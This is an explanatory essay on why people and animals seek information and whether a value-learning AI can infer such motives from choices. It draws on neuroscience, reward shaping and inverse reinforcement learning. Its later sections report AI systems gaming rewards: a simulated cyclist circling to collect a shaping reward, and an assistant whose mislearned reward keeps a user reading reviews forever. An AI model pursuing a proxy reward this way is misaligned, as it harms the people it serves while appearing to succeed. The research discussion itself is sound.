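Both people and monkeys valued information more for the first offer, where the prize was typically further from the average, even though information about the second would have given them more bits. Their preferences followed the standard deviation or something like it, which is further evidence against a fixed reward for each bit.

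Most people avoided risky offers and most of the monkeys sought them, yet both species valued information more when an offer was risky. This is hard to reconcile with theories that use a person's attitude to risk to explain why they prefer to learn outcomes early.

In another version of the task, monkeys valued information more when it came long before the final reveal, especially if the reward was very uncertain. On average, people preferred to learn their prize about 12 seconds earlier, but only 21% of the 210 people in that analysis individually showed a clear preference.

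In two of the monkeys, the researchers recorded 375 neurons in the habenula and 294 in the pallidum, an area that sends signals to it. Many habenula neurons tracked an offer's total value, which combined the amount of juice, the delay and the information. These neurons fired less for better offers. Neurons in the pallidum more often tracked only some of these features. When a habenula neuron fired less than usual for an offer, the monkey was more likely than usual to choose that offer.

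To test whether this activity affects choices, the researchers passed a weak electric current through the habenula for half a second while an offer was on the screen. Stimulation during the second offer made the monkeys less likely to choose it, as if it contained 0.164 ml less juice for one monkey and 0.036 ml less for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no detectable effect. The current may also have activated nerve fibres passing through the area.

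This is good evidence that activity in or around the habenula influences decisions, but it isn't evidence about information in particular, because the current seemed to subtract a fixed amount from the value of whichever offer was on the screen, informative or not. To test the desire for information, stimulation would have to change how much a monkey gives up for information without changing how much it wants juice.

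### The same signals from looking forward

In the savouring model, a pleasant surprise makes the rest of the wait more enjoyable. This could produce the same brain signals even if information had no value of its own.

Suppose a large drink is worth 8 points to a monkey and a small one nothing, and that finding out early is worth 2 points whatever the news. Alternatively, suppose the drinks are worth 6 and 2 points and finding out is worth nothing, but excitement adds 4 points to the wait for a large drink once the monkey knows it is coming. These invented numbers give each cue the same value in both cases:

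| | Reward for knowing | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Cue for a large drink | 8 + 2 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Cue for a small drink | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Meaningless cue | 4 | 4 |

A target that always leads to an informative cue is then worth 6 points, and one that does so half the time is worth 5. The cue for a large drink is therefore worth 4 points more than expected after the first target and 5 more after the second. A neuron that signalled only ordinary prediction errors would respond differently in the two cases, and an observer could easily mistake the difference for an information prediction error.

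Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues made this argument in *The value of what's to come* (2020) and looked for signs of anticipation in the brain. They scanned 39 men who could either find out immediately whether they would see an attractive picture or wait up to 40 seconds without knowing. As in the earlier experiments, the men wanted early news more when the wait was longer. The researchers fitted the savouring model to each man's choices and used it to predict how his brain activity would change.

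During the wait, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, followed the predicted course of anticipation. When news arrived, activity in a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons followed the prediction error for reward and anticipation combined. The hippocampus, which is involved in memory and in imagining the future, responded to the surprise and stayed more active after good news than when the man had received no news. The more a man's choices suggested that surprise boosted his savouring, the stronger the link between his hippocampus and prefrontal area tended to be (a correlation of 0.37).

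These results make the savouring account more plausible, but they don't rule out a reward for information. In the midbrain, the combined signal matched the scans better than an ordinary reward prediction error or a measure of simple surprise did, but neither alternative includes a reward for knowing. The scans also measured activity without altering it, so they can't show that anticipation caused the men's choices.

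Iigaya and colleagues argue that a value for information itself cannot explain why people want early news more when the wait is long or the news is likely to be good. This is a strong objection if the reward for each bit is fixed. The choices of Bromberg-Martin's monkeys suggest instead that the reward grows with the stakes and with how early the news comes, and the objection is weaker against a reward of that kind. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, which measured electrical activity at people's scalps, found signals consistent with both explanations.

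### Mice that give up water

A more recent experiment found that some neurons respond differently to information and water. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex*, trained thirsty mice to choose between two ports that each gave water a quarter of the time, after a 10-second wait. Both ports had smells, but only one port's smells showed whether water was coming. Nature Neuroscience published the work in July 2026.

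Thau (2026), in *Wouldn't you like to know?*, reports that mice chose the informative port 78% of the time and followed it when the researchers moved it to the other side. They also entered it an average of 220 milliseconds faster. When six mice had to trade water for information, they were willing to give up 4 to 6 microlitres per reward.

The information might have had a hidden use, because a mouse that smelled bad news could leave the port, while a mouse without news had a reason to stay and lick. But Bussell and colleagues found that mice stayed close to the ports after bad news. They also tried a version in which mice at either port got a signal, two seconds before the outcome, showing whether water was coming. Mice left both ports during the wait and came back for the water, yet eight mice still chose the informative port 81% of the time. So the freedom to leave probably doesn't explain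 much of the preference.

The researchers also recorded 1,138 neurons from seven mice in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that helps animals judge what options are worth. In the preprint, 19% of the neurons responded differently to a smell that signaled information than to one that signaled none, and 21% responded differently to a smell that signaled water than to one that signaled no water. The two groups overlapped no more than expected by chance.

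Those smells came at different moments, which might have made the responses look more separate than they were. In another task, smells at the start of a trial signalled information, no information, a large drink or a small drink. One computer program trained on the neurons' activity distinguished information from no information 69% of the time, and another distinguished large drinks from small ones 65% of the time. Neither program did better than chance when tested on the other's distinction.

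When the wait was 1 second instead of 10, the neurons responded less strongly to promised information and the mice wanted it less. A dislike of doubt, a pleasure in looking forward and a desire to know early would each fit these results. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, leaves all three explanations open.

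It is also uncertain whether these neurons guide the choice. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex severely disrupted choices between juices. But *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex* (2022) reports that value signals there helped rats learn but did not directly drive their choices. Bussell and colleagues recorded the neurons without switching them off, so their experiment can't show which role the neurons play when animals seek information.

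### Why a reward signal does not reveal the motive

Even a perfect recording of a reward signal would not show why an animal seeks information, because a prediction error reflects what the animal expects to follow as well as any reward that has just arrived. When the informative target appears, the monkey has not yet learned anything about its drink, so the burst of dopamine activity must come from expecting something good. That could be the news itself, an exciting wait or relief from doubt, and the signal would be the same in each case.

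For example, the neurons fired for a shape that signaled a large drink, though the monkeys presumably cared about the shape only because of the water. Similarly, Kobayashi and Hsu could read the value of a bet from activity in people's striatum, though most people want money mainly for what it buys.

Useful information also affects activity in these areas. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, D'Ambrogio, Grohn and colleagues (2026) scanned people who were gathering information to help them choose between options. Activity in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain's dopamine system, reflected the value of gathering more information and the value of making a choice, in opposite directions.

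The separate groups of neurons in mice don't settle the matter either. A brain might track information separately because the animal wants it for its own sake, or because getting information and getting water require different behaviour. Someone can track their money and free time separately while wanting both for a holiday. If a shared signal and a separate one both count as evidence that information is valuable in itself, neither is a very demanding test.

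The value monkeys place on information rises with uncertainty and with the length of the wait, and the recordings show that habenula neurons combine it with the value of juice. The monkeys were therefore not following a rigid rule of always looking, whatever they had to give up. But a flexible habit that adds some value to informative options would fit the recordings just as well as a desire to know would.

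### Brain evidence that could tell the motives apart

A better experiment would remove one of the things that information leads to and see whether the animal still wants the information. Suppose researchers found the brain activity behind a mouse's excitement during the 10-second wait. They could suppress it without affecting the mouse's smell or memory, then give the mouse time to learn that the wait was no longer exciting. If it stopped giving up water for information, it had probably wanted the information for the excitement. If it continued, savouring could not be the whole explanation, and the researchers could run the same test on the distress of not knowing. Mice are well suited to this work because researchers can monitor their brain chemistry and alter their genes, as Jacqueline Gottlieb, a neuroscientist not involved in the mouse study, told Thau.

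Existing methods might also separate the two explanations in the table above. If knowing is worth 2 points whatever the news, the cues for large and small drinks differ by 8 points, and so do the drinks. If excitement is responsible, the cues still differ by 8 points but the drinks differ by only 4, so dopamine neurons should respond more strongly to the cues, relative to unannounced drinks, than they would if knowing were the reward. Neurons may respond to shapes and water on different scales, so researchers would first need to compare the responses to each using cues that the monkey could not savour, perhaps because the drink followed immediately.

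Bad news offers another test. If knowing is rewarding, people and animals should welcome a signal that early news is coming even when every possible outcome is unpleasant, but if savouring and dread are responsible, they should often dislike it. The behavioural evidence is mixed. Iigaya and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided early news of unpleasant outcomes, while Bussell and colleagues cite others in which people and animals wanted to know about unpleasant events, or about events that were already over. An animal might also both want to know and dread the answer, so a weak response to bad news would not prove that it had no desire to know.

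Experiments like these could show that a preference survives without excitement or relief, but learning might still be pleasant in itself. Bussell and colleagues suggest that the value of information may ultimately come from the pleasure it gives. Most people would say that someone who enjoys a song for no further reason wants to hear it for its own sake, and the same could be true of someone who enjoys finding things out. If the pleasure made information only a means, the song would be only a means too, and hardly anyone would want anything except pleasure for its own sake. Recordings can help to show where the pleasure comes from, but whether to call it a further goal or part of wanting to know depends on definitions.

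## Can a value learner tell the two motives apart by watching choices?

A value learner usually has only a record of what a person chose, with no brain recordings. Suppose it watches people play a game in which they open one of two boxes each turn. Box A always pays 5 points. Box B is set before the game to pay either 0 or 8 points, with equal chances, and pays that amount every time the player opens it.

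Nora plans ahead and cares only about points. With two turns left, she opens B first, which pays 4 points on average. On the second turn, she can return to B if it paid 8 or switch to A if it paid 0, which averages 6.5 points. Her total averages 10.5 points, against 10 for opening A twice.

Tom thinks only about the present turn, but finding out how many points B gives is itself worth 1.5 points to him. He values opening B at 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 points and opening A at 5, so he opens B too. On the second turn he has nothing left to find out, so he does what Nora does.

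Watching more first turns won't help the learner tell the two motives apart. B is half a point better for both players, so under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ each opens it first 62% of the time. A learner that started by assigning equal probability to the two motives would still do so after a thousand first turns. Deducting points for opening B doesn't help either, since both players would give up as much as half a point to open it.

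With one turn left and B still closed, Nora opens A, because 5 points is more than 4. Tom still opens B. If their choices are noisy, Nora opens B 27% of the time on this turn and Tom 62%. If the learner sees a player open B on the last turn, the probability that the player is like Tom rises from 50% to 70%. After three games in which the player does this, it is 93%.

The most that each player would pay to open B for the first time depends on the number of turns left:

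| Turns left | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (she would want 1 point to do it) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Many people presumably both plan ahead and like finding things out. Such a person would give up 0.5 points for information with one turn left, 2 with two and 3.5 with three. The amount they give up on the last turn therefore measures their taste for information, and the increase with each extra turn measures their planning. The Horizon Task compares long and short games for much the same reason.

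### Changing one thing at a time

But people may also take more risks when they have turns left to make up for a bad result, as Nussenbaum and Daw pointed out about their apple-picking game. To rule this out, an experimenter could keep two turns but refill B at random before each one, so that opening it reveals nothing about the next turn. Nora would then open A both times, while Tom would still open B if he wants to know what is in it now.

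Opening B is also a gamble, so a player who opens it on the last turn may simply like risk. Showing every player what is in B, whichever box they open, helps tell this motive from curiosity. Tom can then take the 5 points from A and still get his answer, while a player who likes gambling will still choose B. This doesn't separate Tom from Nora with two turns left, because she would also open A first and use what she learned about B on her second turn.

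The cleanest test is to sell players a look inside B after they have opened A on the last turn. They then have no more turns and no gamble to take, so Nora should pay nothing and Tom should pay up to 1.5 points.

| Change to the game | Nora | Tom | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn left instead of two | Opens A | Opens B | A player who opens B may like risk or have a habit of trying new things |
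| B refilled before each turn | Opens A | Opens B | The player may not believe in the refill |
| B's payment hidden until the game ends | Opens A | Opens B if he will wait for the answer | An impatient Tom looks like Nora |
| B shown to everyone after each turn | Opens A first | Opens A | A player who opens B probably likes the gamble |
| A look at B for sale after the last turn | Pays nothing | Pays up to 1.5 | The player may have a use for the answer outside the game |
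| Early news for sale before a delayed result | Pays nothing | Depends on why he wants to know | The player may use the news to plan |

The last row can help explain Tom's taste. If he enjoys looking forward to a prize or dislikes being in doubt, he should pay more for early news when the wait is longer. If he gets a fixed reward for each bit of information, he should pay nothing.

Habits, misunderstandings and hidden uses can all make Nora look like Tom. A habit of opening closed boxes would produce most of the results in Tom's column. Experimenters can catch some misunderstandings by asking players what they think the answer could change, which a system that only watches choices cannot do.

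Hidden uses are harder to catch and easy to create. Suppose Nora is on her last turn but thinks there is a chance $q$ of another. Opening B loses her 1 point now and gains her $1.5q$ points later, on average, so she should open it whenever $q$ is above two-thirds. A learner that relies on the experimenter's stated number of turns would then wrongly infer that she has a taste for information.

Outside the laboratory, a learner must mostly wait for such variation to occur naturally, for example when somebody tries a new restaurant on the last night of a holiday. Rawat and Rust describe two results that explain why variation helps. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the person in two environments where actions lead to different enough results. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that people with different planning horizons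 reveal both their rewards and how much they discount the future. Refilling B and changing the number of turns are simple examples of these ideas.

### A liking for information that never shows

Some rewards don't change the best way to behave, however many turns there are. Engineers discovered this while trying to help machines learn faster. A machine that gets a reward only at its goal may take a long time to find it, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

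This can go badly wrong. In a lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this problem. The engineer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and pays the machine for changes in the score:

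$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The cyclist would then lose on the way out whatever it had gained on the way in. Over $T$ steps, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The scores between the first and last cancel. The starting score is the same whatever the machine does, so if every route also ends with the same score, the added rewards cannot change which route is better. They lower the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The differences between actions stay the same, so the added rewards don't affect noisy choices that follow the Boltzmann rule either.

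A situation can include what somebody knows. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extended the theorem to potentials that depend on everything an agent has seen so far. The potential could therefore measure certainty, and $F$ would then be a reward for becoming more certain.

In the box game, suppose there is no discounting, and a player's potential is −1.5 until they know what B pays and 0 afterward. Opening B for the first time so gives them a bonus of 1.5 points, the same as Tom's. Suppose also that a host opens B for everyone at the end, so a player who never opened it gets the bonus then.

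If this player plans ahead as Nora does, they will make the same choices she does. On the last turn, opening A gives 5 points plus 1.5 when the host opens B, and opening B gives 4 points plus 1.5 immediately. A is better by 1 point, as it is for Nora. A value learner therefore could not tell from any record of this player's choices that they like finding out.

The result depends on several conditions:

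- Certainty must count equally at the end whatever the player did. Without discounting, Klassen notes, the final potential must be zero. If the host left B closed, a player who opened A would never get the bonus. Opening B on the last turn would then be worth 5.5 points against 5, and the player's taste would show.
- The bonus must use the same discounting as the points. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives the player 0.15 points for each turn spent in doubt, which makes up for getting the 1.5 points later. A player who discounts the future and gets a plain 1.5 points for finding out would rather find out early, and might give up points to do so.
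- The player must plan properly. Tom looks only at the present turn, so he never considers that the host will open B later, and the bonus changes his choice.

People who are still learning may not meet the last condition. In one simulation by Lidayan and colleagues, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the agent received a bonus derived from a potential based on the number of different levers it had tried, it tried more levers than it did without a bonus, but still settled on the right one. A person with this kind of bonus might show it in their choices while learning but not afterwards. But a bonus for variety in the last ten pulls kept the agent switching between the right lever and useless ones.

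Lidayan and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best behaviour in at least one setting. A learner that could choose the setting could therefore, in principle, detect such a bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many bonuses that engineers use to encourage exploration do not naturally have this form.

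A penalty for every moment of doubt can also change choices, because its total depends on how long the doubt lasts. A potential-based bonus, by contrast, adds up to the same total on every route that ends with the same certainty. Suppose a player loses 0.1 points for each minute of doubt about B, and the host opens B some time after the last turn. If the wait is 5 minutes, opening A is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 points, so the player chooses it over B, which is worth 4. If the wait is 20 minutes, A is worth only 3 points and the player chooses B. The uncertainty penalty that Bennett and colleagues fitted to the card game could affect choices for the same reason, since paying for the informative cards ended the doubt sooner.

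### What economists can recover from ordinary records

Economists have long tried to infer preferences from records of decisions they could not arrange. They face a more general form of the same problem, because a full description of someone's rewards, beliefs and discounting has many more unknowns than a record of choices can determine.

Rawat and Rust give a striking example. A learner can always explain a person's behaviour by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it:

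$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

A reward function can fit the record of Nora's choices perfectly while treating all of her foresight as an immediate liking for B. If she opens B on 62% of first turns, it gives B a reward half a point higher than A's. It fits even if she is assumed to plan ahead, because it makes all future situations equally good, so planning never changes a choice.

To get a single answer, economists have to make an assumption, often that they know the reward for one action in every situation. For instance, Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who pay for serialised fiction one episode at a time. The researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on, which let them separate the reward of the current episode from the value of being able to continue. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit every past choice, but it may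 make wrong predictions when prices or rules change.

Economists also often assume that they know how much people discount the future, and in the box game this assumption can lead a learner to infer a taste for information that isn't there. If the learner thinks that Nora counts next turn's points at half their value, opening B first is worth 4 + 3.25 = 7.25 points and opening A is worth 7.5. To explain why she opens B, the learner must assume that finding out is itself worth at least 0.25 points to her. If it assumed that she counts next turn's points at more than two-thirds of their value, it could explain her choice without this bonus.

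In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a preference about the timing of news from a record of one manager's choices. Harold Zuercher managed a fleet of buses, and John Rust published a well-known analysis of his decisions in 1987. Each month Zuercher could replace a bus's engine at a known cost or keep it and face rising maintenance costs. According to Lu and colleagues, replacing an engine also settles the uncertainty about engine failure earlier, so a manager's choices might show whether he prefers to settle such uncertainty early or late.

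Their model belongs to the same family as the Kreps–Porteus formula. The parameter $\alpha$ mainly measures how much the manager dislikes risk, and $\rho$ measures how much he dislikes ups and downs from month to month. He prefers early resolution if $\alpha$ is larger and late resolution if $\rho$ is larger. If they are equal, he doesn't care about timing.

The estimates were 0.10 for $\alpha$ and 0.56 for $\rho$, which suggests that Zuercher preferred late resolution. However, the standard error of $\alpha$ was 0.51, larger than the gap between the two estimates. A comparison with a model in which timing doesn't matter gave a p-value of 0.097, so chance could explain the better fit. Lu and colleagues also leave open whether choices like these are enough to determine all the model's parameters.

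The effect on the other estimates matters more for a value learner. When the researchers assumed that Zuercher didn't care about timing, the estimated maintenance cost per mile fell by more than two-thirds, and his estimated dislike of risk rose. The two models also differed by a factor of about two on the steady monthly payment that would leave him as well off as his uncertain income. So a learner that leaves out preferences about information can get other preferences wrong, even if it isn't meant to model curiosity.

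Such preferences are hard to detect in the bus records, because nobody ever offered Zuercher news by itself. The estimate of his attitude to timing comes entirely from the difference between two other estimates, so it depends on the formulas that the researchers chose. Choices between options that differ only in when the news arrives would be much better evidence.

### Wants and ways of choosing

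All these methods assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without such assumptions. Their *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. If $R$ is the reward function and $p$ the planner, the learner sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

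They proved that some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour. The proof is very short, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Here are three explanations that fit everything Tom does:

- He wants nothing at all, and simply behaves this way.
- He thinks only about the present, and each thing he does is exactly what he finds rewarding.
- He thinks only about the present and always picks what he likes least, and each thing he does is exactly what he hates.

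Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations won't rule out these absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Tom's behaviour, and the absurd ones contain little else. A sensible explanation must also separate what he wants from the mistakes he makes, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so "Tom likes points and pursues them" is about as simple as "Tom hates points and pursues what he hates".

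Watching Tom in more situations doesn't help either, because the absurd explanations fit his behaviour in all of them. Whatever the learner then does on his behalf, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under at least one of the reward functions that fit his behaviour.

The theorem applies to curiosity. Tom might have a taste for information that makes finding out what B pays worth 1.5 points to him. Or he might care only about points and plan with an exploration heuristic that overrates closed boxes by 1.5 points. In both cases he compares 5.5 with 5 and opens B. If the heuristic responds to each change in the game just as the taste would, none of the tests can tell them apart.

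One reply to this argument is that simplicity depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that no such language is reasonable. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Another reply is that people infer one another's wants all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions* that don't come from observation alone. A value learner could use the same assumptions if somebody built them in. For instance, it might assume that if a person would drop a habit after seeing that it achieves nothing, they didn't want the habit for its own sake.

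Researchers have also made progress by considering only a few plausible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning, and an attempt to learn the planner itself, partly from examples where the reward is already known. In the box game, a learner could first watch Tom choose between payments he can see, such as 4 points now and 7 next turn, or 5 points each turn. If he takes the 5 and 5, he probably doesn't plan ahead, so his reason for opening B is unlikely to be Nora's. This assumes he plans the same way when a box is closed.

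A more ambitious proposal treats biases as sensible behaviour for creatures with limited brainpower in the environments where they evolved, which could give a learner reasonable expectations about exploration heuristics. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they don't.

A learner may also not need to settle on one motive. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. For example, a learner can predict that Tom will open B on the last turn without knowing whether he has a taste or a heuristic. To act for him, it needs to know which he has, because he would presumably want it to respect a taste but might welcome help correcting a mistake.

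These replies make the theorem less alarming. A learner can make assumptions, and modest ones are enough to rule out a Tom who hates everything he does. But modest assumptions about planning help much less in telling a taste for information from a heuristic, since both plausibly describe an ordinary person.

### Mistaking curiosity for carelessness

Many value learners leave out information and explain choices only by outcomes and noise. Suppose such a learner watches Tom on 100 last turns, and he opens B 62 times. In its model, B is worth 4 points and A is worth 5, so Tom picks the worse box more often than not. The Boltzmann rule never gives the worse option more than a 50% chance, so the best fit sets $\beta$ to zero, which treats his choices as random.

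Other choices would correct this only partly. Suppose the learner also sees Tom choose 100 times between 4 and 5 points in open boxes, where he takes the 5 points 73 times. In the learner's model, the better option is worth 1 point more in all 200 choices, and Tom picks it 111 times. The best fit is a $\beta$ of about 0.22, although the true value is 1. The learner would then expect him to take 5 points over nothing only 75% of the time, when he would do so more than 99% of the time. Because the learner treats his curiosity as noise, it also underestimates how much he cares about points.

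Economists attribute noise in choices to unseen considerations, and curiosity could be one of them. That doesn't solve the problem, because their standard models assume that these considerations vary independently from one occasion to the next, while Tom likes getting answers every time he faces a closed box.

### Mistaking curiosity for a love of risk

A learner can also attribute choices driven by curiosity to the wrong preference. In the experiments in Matthews, Cooper and colleagues (2023), *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*, people could accept or refuse bets on a slot machine with five windows. Each bet had an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, at most 50 cents. If a player accepted, the windows opened one per second, and the result appeared a second after the last one opened.

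Some windows were informative and showed happy faces for a win and sad faces for a loss. The others showed happy or sad faces at random. Before deciding whether to accept, the player could see how many windows would be informative. The windows opened only after the player had accepted, so they could not help with the decision. The odds were always the same. A player who cared only about the money and the risk should therefore have accepted equally often however many windows were informative.

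People accepted more bets when the windows were more informative. In the first experiment, 22 people accepted 67% of bets when no windows were informative and 80% when all five were. In the third, with 20 people, the figures were 61% and 84%. A learner that saw only the fully informative machine in the third experiment, and had no term for information, would infer that these people were very fond of gambling. Under the Boltzmann rule, accepting 84% of bets implies that betting is worth about 1.7 units more than refusing, where a unit is $1/\beta$, while accepting 61% implies a difference of only about 0.4 units. On this rough calculation from group averages, about three-quarters of the apparent love of risk came from the chance to watch the result emerge.

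Such a learner might then recommend risky investments to someone who bets mainly to make a football match more exciting. To avoid this mistake, it would need to see the same bet with different amounts of information, as in this experiment.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the results. The researchers asked people afterwards how they had decided, and excluded six across the last two experiments who did not believe the odds were fixed and even. Including them did not change the pattern. Boredom is also unlikely to explain the results, since accepted bets showed happy and sad faces even when the faces meant nothing.

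Adding a term for information would help only if it had the right form. Matthews and colleagues compared several models of the choices in all three experiments, scoring each for fit (lower is better). A model with no effect of information scored 15,120, and one that rewarded each reduction in uncertainty scored 14,683. The best model, at 14,643, rewarded only the chance that the windows would settle the result before the end. That chance is zero with one or two informative windows, 25% with three, and 62.5% with four. But showing the informative windows first rather than last made no clear difference in the third experiment, so people may have cared more about seeing the result settled than about learning it a second or two sooner.

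People also accepted fewer bets with one informative window than with none (58% against 63% across all three experiments). The researchers suggest that a single clue could arouse dread without settling anything, but say the effect needs replication. If it is real, a learner that gave people a fixed bonus for every bit of information would wrongly expect one informative window to make a bet more attractive.

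## Should a value learner treat curiosity as an end or as a means?

To act for curious people, a value learner needs to know why they are curious. Suppose Lena's bicycle clicks, and she has spent an evening trying to work out why. An assistant recognises the sound of a worn pedal bearing. If Lena only wants a quiet bicycle, the assistant should book a repair. If she values knowing the cause as an end, it should also tell her what was wrong. If she values the search itself, it should leave the puzzle to her and perhaps offer a hint.

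The scores below are invented. A working bicycle is worth 10 points, listening to an explanation takes 1 point of Lena's time, and working out the fault takes 5 points of effort. Knowing the fault is worth 4 points to her if she wants to know it, and finding it herself is worth 8 if she wants to solve the problem on her own.

| What Lena wants | Repair it | Repair it and explain | Leave it to her, with hints |
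|---|---|---|---|
| Only a quiet bicycle | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| To know what was wrong | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| To find out for herself | 10 | 9 | 13 |

With a bicycle, the wrong guess loses her at most 5 points, but other mistakes are more serious. An assistant that treats curiosity as a means might choose a patient's treatment well and never mention the diagnosis. One that treats knowing as an end might tell someone at risk of Huntington's disease a test result they had decided not to hear, or give away the ending of a detective novel. One that treats finding out as an end might leave a person with chest pain to puzzle over the symptoms.

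Wrongly withholding the answer is the easier mistake to undo, because the assistant can still explain the fault tomorrow but can't make Lena forget what it has told her. When nothing is urgent, it should probably wait for her to ask.

Some evidence suggests that people like to find things out for themselves. Metcalfe, Kennedy-Pyers and Vuorre (2021), in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, showed students general-knowledge questions with two buttons, one that revealed the whole answer and moved the task along, and one that revealed a single letter. In the second of three experiments, students waited 4.2 seconds before asking for the whole answer when they were curious and 3.1 seconds when they were not. They also looked at more letters first when curious (3.3 versus 2.0). The third experiment left out questions whose answers the students said they knew, and the pattern was the same.

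The waiting times are weak evidence, because students had to press the answer button to reach the next question and may have hurried through questions that bored them. The hints are more convincing, because students who wanted only the answer could have revealed it with one click, but many curious students uncovered it letter by letter.

### When a learner rewards the search

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that mistaking a means for an end can be disastrous, even though the person does want the means. In the paper's first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she eats them for her health and would love ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

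The paper's main example has three situations and is easy to adapt to information. Sam loves concerts, and going to one is worth 20 points. Reading reviews to choose one is a chore, worth −1 point an evening. On an ordinary evening nothing happens, and there is a 1% chance that a new concert season starts the next day. When a season starts, Sam reads reviews for one evening, goes to a concert the next, and goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 evenings on average and brings 19 points, or about 0.19 points an evening.

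Suppose a learner wrongly gives each evening of reviews a reward of 1 point. Under this reward, Sam's usual life brings 21 points in 102 evenings, or about 0.21 an evening, while reading reviews every evening brings 1 point an evening. An assistant that maximised this reward would keep Sam reading reviews forever. Sam would lose a point every evening and never hear a concert. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward produces this result if the prize is large and rare enough.

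The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons can produce far more than a slight mix of reward and value. People watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens within each clip. If they also consider where each clip leads, the reward learned for a clip includes rewards that come later. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip is a single step and the comparisons link all the situations, the learned reward equals the full value plus a constant. For Sam, an evening of reviews would score 18.6 points more than an ordinary evening, almost as much as the concert's 19.8.

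The theorems about severe harm cover only this small example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same trouble wherever the best things come rarely and the steps toward them are unpleasant but easy to repeat. Looking for information often fits that description. A learner could reduce the danger by keeping track of what Sam knows, because reviews help only until Sam has picked a concert. The fiftieth review then leads to no later benefit that the learner could mistake for a reward.

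A system that keeps showing people new things because they look at them makes a similar error. People may look because they enjoy novelty, or because they hope to find a useful answer, a friend's news or something funny. If the system counts every look as a reward, it will keep supplying things to look at whether or not people find what they came for. Someone who likes novelty may be happy with this feed, while someone who wanted one answer wastes the evening, yet both could leave the same viewing record.

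### Writing down why someone wants to know

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that the confusion of means with ends starts with how researchers represent what people want. A utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A learner that sees her get the injection may wrongly conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and fail to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

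His remedy is to split the value of an outcome $o$ into its intrinsic worth $r(o)$ and the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) = {}& \big[V(x)\,P(x\mid o) + V(\neg x)\,P(\neg x\mid o)\big]\\ &- \big[V(x)\,P(x\mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)\,P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $\neg x$ means that $x$ does not happen. The probabilities are the person's own, and they should reflect what $o$ would cause, not what it is correlated with. Being vaccinated has a large impact for someone who catches the flu easily and none for someone who is already immune. The sum should include only direct effects, or it will count some benefits twice, because $V(x)$ already includes the value of whatever $x$ leads to.

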